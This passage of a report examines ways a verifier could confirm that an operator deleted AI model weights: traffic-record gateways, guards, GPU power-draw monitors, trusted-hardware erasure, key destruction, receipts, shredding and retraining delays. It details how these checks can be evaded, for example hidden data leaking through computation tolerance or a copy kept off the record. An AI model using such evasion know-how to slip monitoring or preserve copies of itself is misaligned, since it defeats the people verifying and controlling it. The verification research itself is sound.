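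Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide a light signal without any electronics, let each side watch what the other's components send. The operator can confirm that only hashes go to the verifier, while the verifier relies on its own hash processor. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs. The verifier still has to trust that no other connection leaves the building.

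If the operator sent the weights through this gateway, the record would include them, and the verifier might pick them for checking. But a single copy may be a tiny share of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At about 200 bytes of traffic per token, the cluster would send about 6.9 million gigabytes a day. A 500 GB model would make up only 0.007 per cent of that, and the verifier would need to check about 41,000 equal-sized records for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

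The verifier also has to tolerate small differences when it has a computation repeated, because the result can vary slightly for harmless technical reasons. In the worst case, according to Cankaya and colleagues, this tolerance could let through about 40 megabits per second of hidden data, enough for a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect computations that repeat exactly to close most of this gap, and cite recent work that achieves exact repetition under fixed conditions. They have tested parts of the design in a software simulation but haven't built the gateway.

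To support the no-copy premise of a deletion claim, the record must also start before the model exists, because it doesn't cover the time before the gateway was installed.

The record can also create another copy of the weights. The operator has to store the traffic behind the hashes for as long as the verifier may ask for it, and if the operator loaded the weights through the gateway, that archive contains them. The operator also needs the weights to repeat old computations. The verifier therefore has to finish its checks before the operator deletes the weights. The operator then has to delete the archive too, after which nobody can recheck the old traffic.

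### Guards and storage inspections

A traffic record doesn't show what people carry in or out of the building, and a 500 GB model fits on a single portable drive. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the parties monitor the building physically, but leave the methods to others. They compare the problem to an insider threat, since the aim is to stop the operator from communicating secretly with its own hardware.

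Guards and inspectors observe the people and equipment that enter and leave the site. To support a claim of deletion, they would need a list of every drive that could have held the weights, including backups and replaced parts. The simplest rule would be that no storage device leaves the site before the wipe, except to be destroyed under supervision. The inspectors could then compare the drives on site with the list and have each one wiped or destroyed.

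The verifier has to trust its inspectors and trust that the list is complete. The operator has to let foreign inspectors near its equipment and trust them not to steal anything. Cankaya and colleagues give no detection rate for physical monitoring, so the verifier can't calculate that method's reliability the way it can for challenges. A figure such as the 5 per cent in the earlier example is therefore a matter of judgement.

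### Checks of declared work by power draw

The verifier can also measure the electricity a GPU uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The verifier owns the probe, and the operator can't touch it.

Kimpson first recorded the current during permitted work: reading requests, generating replies and idling. He then fitted a statistical model to these recordings. The model flags any five-second stretch of current that doesn't resemble them, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

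With a complete reference, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training in each group of disguised runs. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the GPU was generating replies for less than half an hour of that time, so the rate during normal work could be as high as six an hour.

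The reference is the weak point:

- If it leaves out a permitted kind of work, the monitor may raise constant alarms. In one test, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle.
- If it includes forbidden training, the monitor may miss such training later without raising any alarm on permitted work. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording.
- If it comes from a single session, it may not suit other days. A short reference of this kind flagged 29 per cent of permitted work on the other days.

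Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles permitted work, because a monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. His experiment used a small model with 168 million parameters, and he didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, not that the GPU was training a model, let alone that the operator broke an agreement.

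This evidence supports the no-copy premise only indirectly. The probe measures a GPU's current, but copying a file mostly uses disks and network cards, so the verifier can't rely on the probe to detect a file being copied off the machine. The probe can help show that the operator didn't secretly train another version missing from the verifier's list. It might also reveal later use of a surviving copy on monitored GPUs, but Kimpson tested it on hidden training, not on the use of a different model to answer requests.

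The no-copy premise therefore rests mainly on traffic records and guards, which have to cover the same period without gaps. This seems feasible for a model that the operator trains under monitoring from the start. For a model that has been in ordinary use for a year, with backups and employees who had access, the verifier would have to rely on sworn statements and later investigation for everything that happened before monitoring began.

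### Trusted hardware

Other ways to back a claim of deletion make different demands on trust. De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *PURE*, extend a remote attestation system for microcontrollers so that it can also prove erasure. According to Tsudik, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining Provably Secure Services from Formally Verified Remote Attestation*, a set of slides on the system, the erasure takes four steps:

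1. The verifier names a region of memory and sends a fresh challenge.
2. Ordinary, untrusted software on the device writes zeros over the region.
3. The trusted part of the device computes an authentication code over the challenge and the region, using a secret key.
4. The verifier computes the code for a region full of zeros and compares the two.

Filling memory with zeros works here because ordinary software cannot access the key, though the same fill would be useless in a proof of secure erasure. Only the trusted part can compute the code, and it always reads the real memory. A hardware module monitors seven signals in the processor and restarts the device if any software breaks the rules.

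PURE's additions increase the hardware by 0.4 per cent. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues report that proving a software update, an erasure and a restart together takes hundreds of milliseconds. They also formally verified the changes to the trusted components. PURE doesn't need to isolate the device or fill its entire memory.

But the proof assumes that the adversary is malware that controls the software and can't change the hardware, not a state that owns the chip and distrusts the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. PURE also targets microcontrollers with only tens of kilobytes of memory, so extending it to an AI server would take a great deal of new work. Even then, it would cover only the server, not copies made earlier.

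### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure is the only one of these methods that can work on copies in unknown places. If the operator has always stored its weights encrypted, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies this to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and often keep notes on past conversations. Deleting a user's message isn't enough, because the agent may have copied its contents into later summaries. The paper's system, Linera, derives the key for each note from the keys of everything the model was given when writing it. Destroying the key for one message makes all the notes based on that message unreadable.

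In their largest test, they planted 71 secrets in conversations, had the system forget them, and gave an attacker all the files and current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets with ordinary deletion, 67 with a separate key for each item, and none with Linera's strict rule. Separate keys failed mostly because the model had copied the secrets into other notes. Weights have the same problem, since destroying the original's key would not erase a fine-tuned or compressed version stored under a different key.

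Ameur and colleagues write that an operator could show that no key for the forgotten data exists anywhere. Their proof doesn't support this against a dishonest operator, because it assumes that the attacker sees the keys only after the deletion, and a dishonest operator could have kept a copy from before. They acknowledge that no storage scheme can cover anything copied out before the deletion request.

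Cryptographic erasure therefore replaces the assumption that the weights were never copied elsewhere with the assumption that neither the key nor the decrypted weights were. This is an improvement if the key never leaves a secure module that both sides trust. Otherwise it may be worse, because a key is far easier to hide than the weights. The method also works well with a memory wipe. The wipe removes the decrypted weights from the servers, and destroying the key makes the encrypted backups useless.

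### Deletion receipts

Some software issues a receipt when it deletes something. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that removes a fact from three indexes, then searches the underlying tables to confirm that it is gone. The receipt reports full erasure only if all three searches find nothing. The system seals the receipt with the installation's own key. The receipt does not cover backups or copies on other machines.

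Such a check is useful to an honest operator, because deletion often fails in practice. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports that no agent memory system in its tests fully carried out more than 1.5 per cent of requests to forget. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that language models keep information even when they claim to have forgotten it. After Ameur and colleagues deleted memories from mem0, an open-source memory program, its files still contained all three planted secrets, although none of the remaining memories mentioned them.

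A receipt adds little for a verifier that distrusts the operator, because the operator controls the software, the database and the key. The seal shows only that someone with the key issued the receipt and that nobody without the key has changed it since. The receipt may still have legal value, like the sworn statements in the FTC's orders, because it commits the operator to a specific claim that may later turn out to be false.

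### Physical destruction

A shredded drive can't hold a model, whatever software its controller was running. Shredding also destroys spare flash, which a memory wipe can't reach. The verifier has to watch the destruction and know that the shredded drives are the ones that held the weights, so it still needs a complete list of parts. Like wiping, shredding leaves copies on other drives intact.

Instead of destroying the whole server, the operator could shred the drives and wipe the main memory and GPU memory. This would avoid wiping the drives, the slowest part of the process, and save most of the hardware's value, since GPUs usually cost much more than drives. The remaining parts may contain small flash chips, which the parties would have to check or remove.

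| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What it shows | Cost | Hardware survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | Its count of the memory, and isolation or timing | Nearly all the counted memory held the fill | Up to a day or more of downtime | Yes |
| Attestation with trusted hardware (PURE) | The chip and its secret key | The chosen memory held only zeros | 0.4% more hardware on a microcontroller | Yes |
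| Cryptographic erasure | That no copy of the key or decrypted data exists | Encrypted copies are unreadable, wherever they are | Encryption from the start | Yes |
| Deletion receipt | The software and its operator | The software reported finding no trace where it looked | Very little | Yes |
| Physical destruction | Witnesses and the list of parts | The destroyed parts hold nothing | New parts | No |

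### Retraining a deleted model

Even after deleting every copy of a model, the operator may still have the training data and code, and could use them to train an equally capable model with different weights. Critics could therefore object that deletion achieves nothing lasting.

But retraining costs money and time, and the verifier can estimate both. If the original training took G GPU-days and the operator can use N similar GPUs, retraining takes about G/N days. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures for a 54-day period in the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. That period alone amounts to about 885,000 GPU-days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, repeating it would cost about $42 million, and repeating the whole training would cost more. The delay depends on the available hardware:

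| Similar GPUs available | Time to repeat the 54-day period |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 years |
| 16,384 | 54 days |
| 100,000 | 9 days |

These times cover only part of the training, and they assume that the work divides perfectly among the GPUs, which is optimistic for the largest cluster. In other respects they may be too long, because the operator already knows which settings worked and doesn't have to repeat failed experiments, and newer chips may be faster. Saved intermediate versions can shorten retraining even more. If a version from 90 per cent of the way through training survives, the operator has to repeat only the last tenth, so the parties have to delete such versions along with the finished model.

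Deleting the training data too can increase the delay. The order against Everalbum required the deletion of certain photos and face embeddings. An operator that has to collect the data again may need much longer, or may no longer be able to get it legally.

The agent memories in *Forget the Lineage* show the same effect on a small scale. Forgetting 1 per cent of the messages destroyed 73 per cent of the notes based on them and cut the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8. Ameur and colleagues then had the model rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages, which took 19 minutes on one GPU and raised the score to 27.9. The useful notes could be restored quickly because most of their source messages had survived, and the new versions did not use the forgotten ones. Similarly, a company that has to delete a model because of some unlawfully collected photos could lawfully train a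 new one without them.

Whether the delay is worth the effort depends on the purpose of the deletion. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter in an agreement meant to last for years, unless the verifier could also detect the retraining. Training on thousands of GPUs for days or weeks is much easier to notice than a hidden drive, and power measurements and audits of declared work are meant to reveal such activity. An operator with a hidden copy wouldn't have to retrain, and could load a 500 GB model in ten seconds over a link that carries 50 GB per second.
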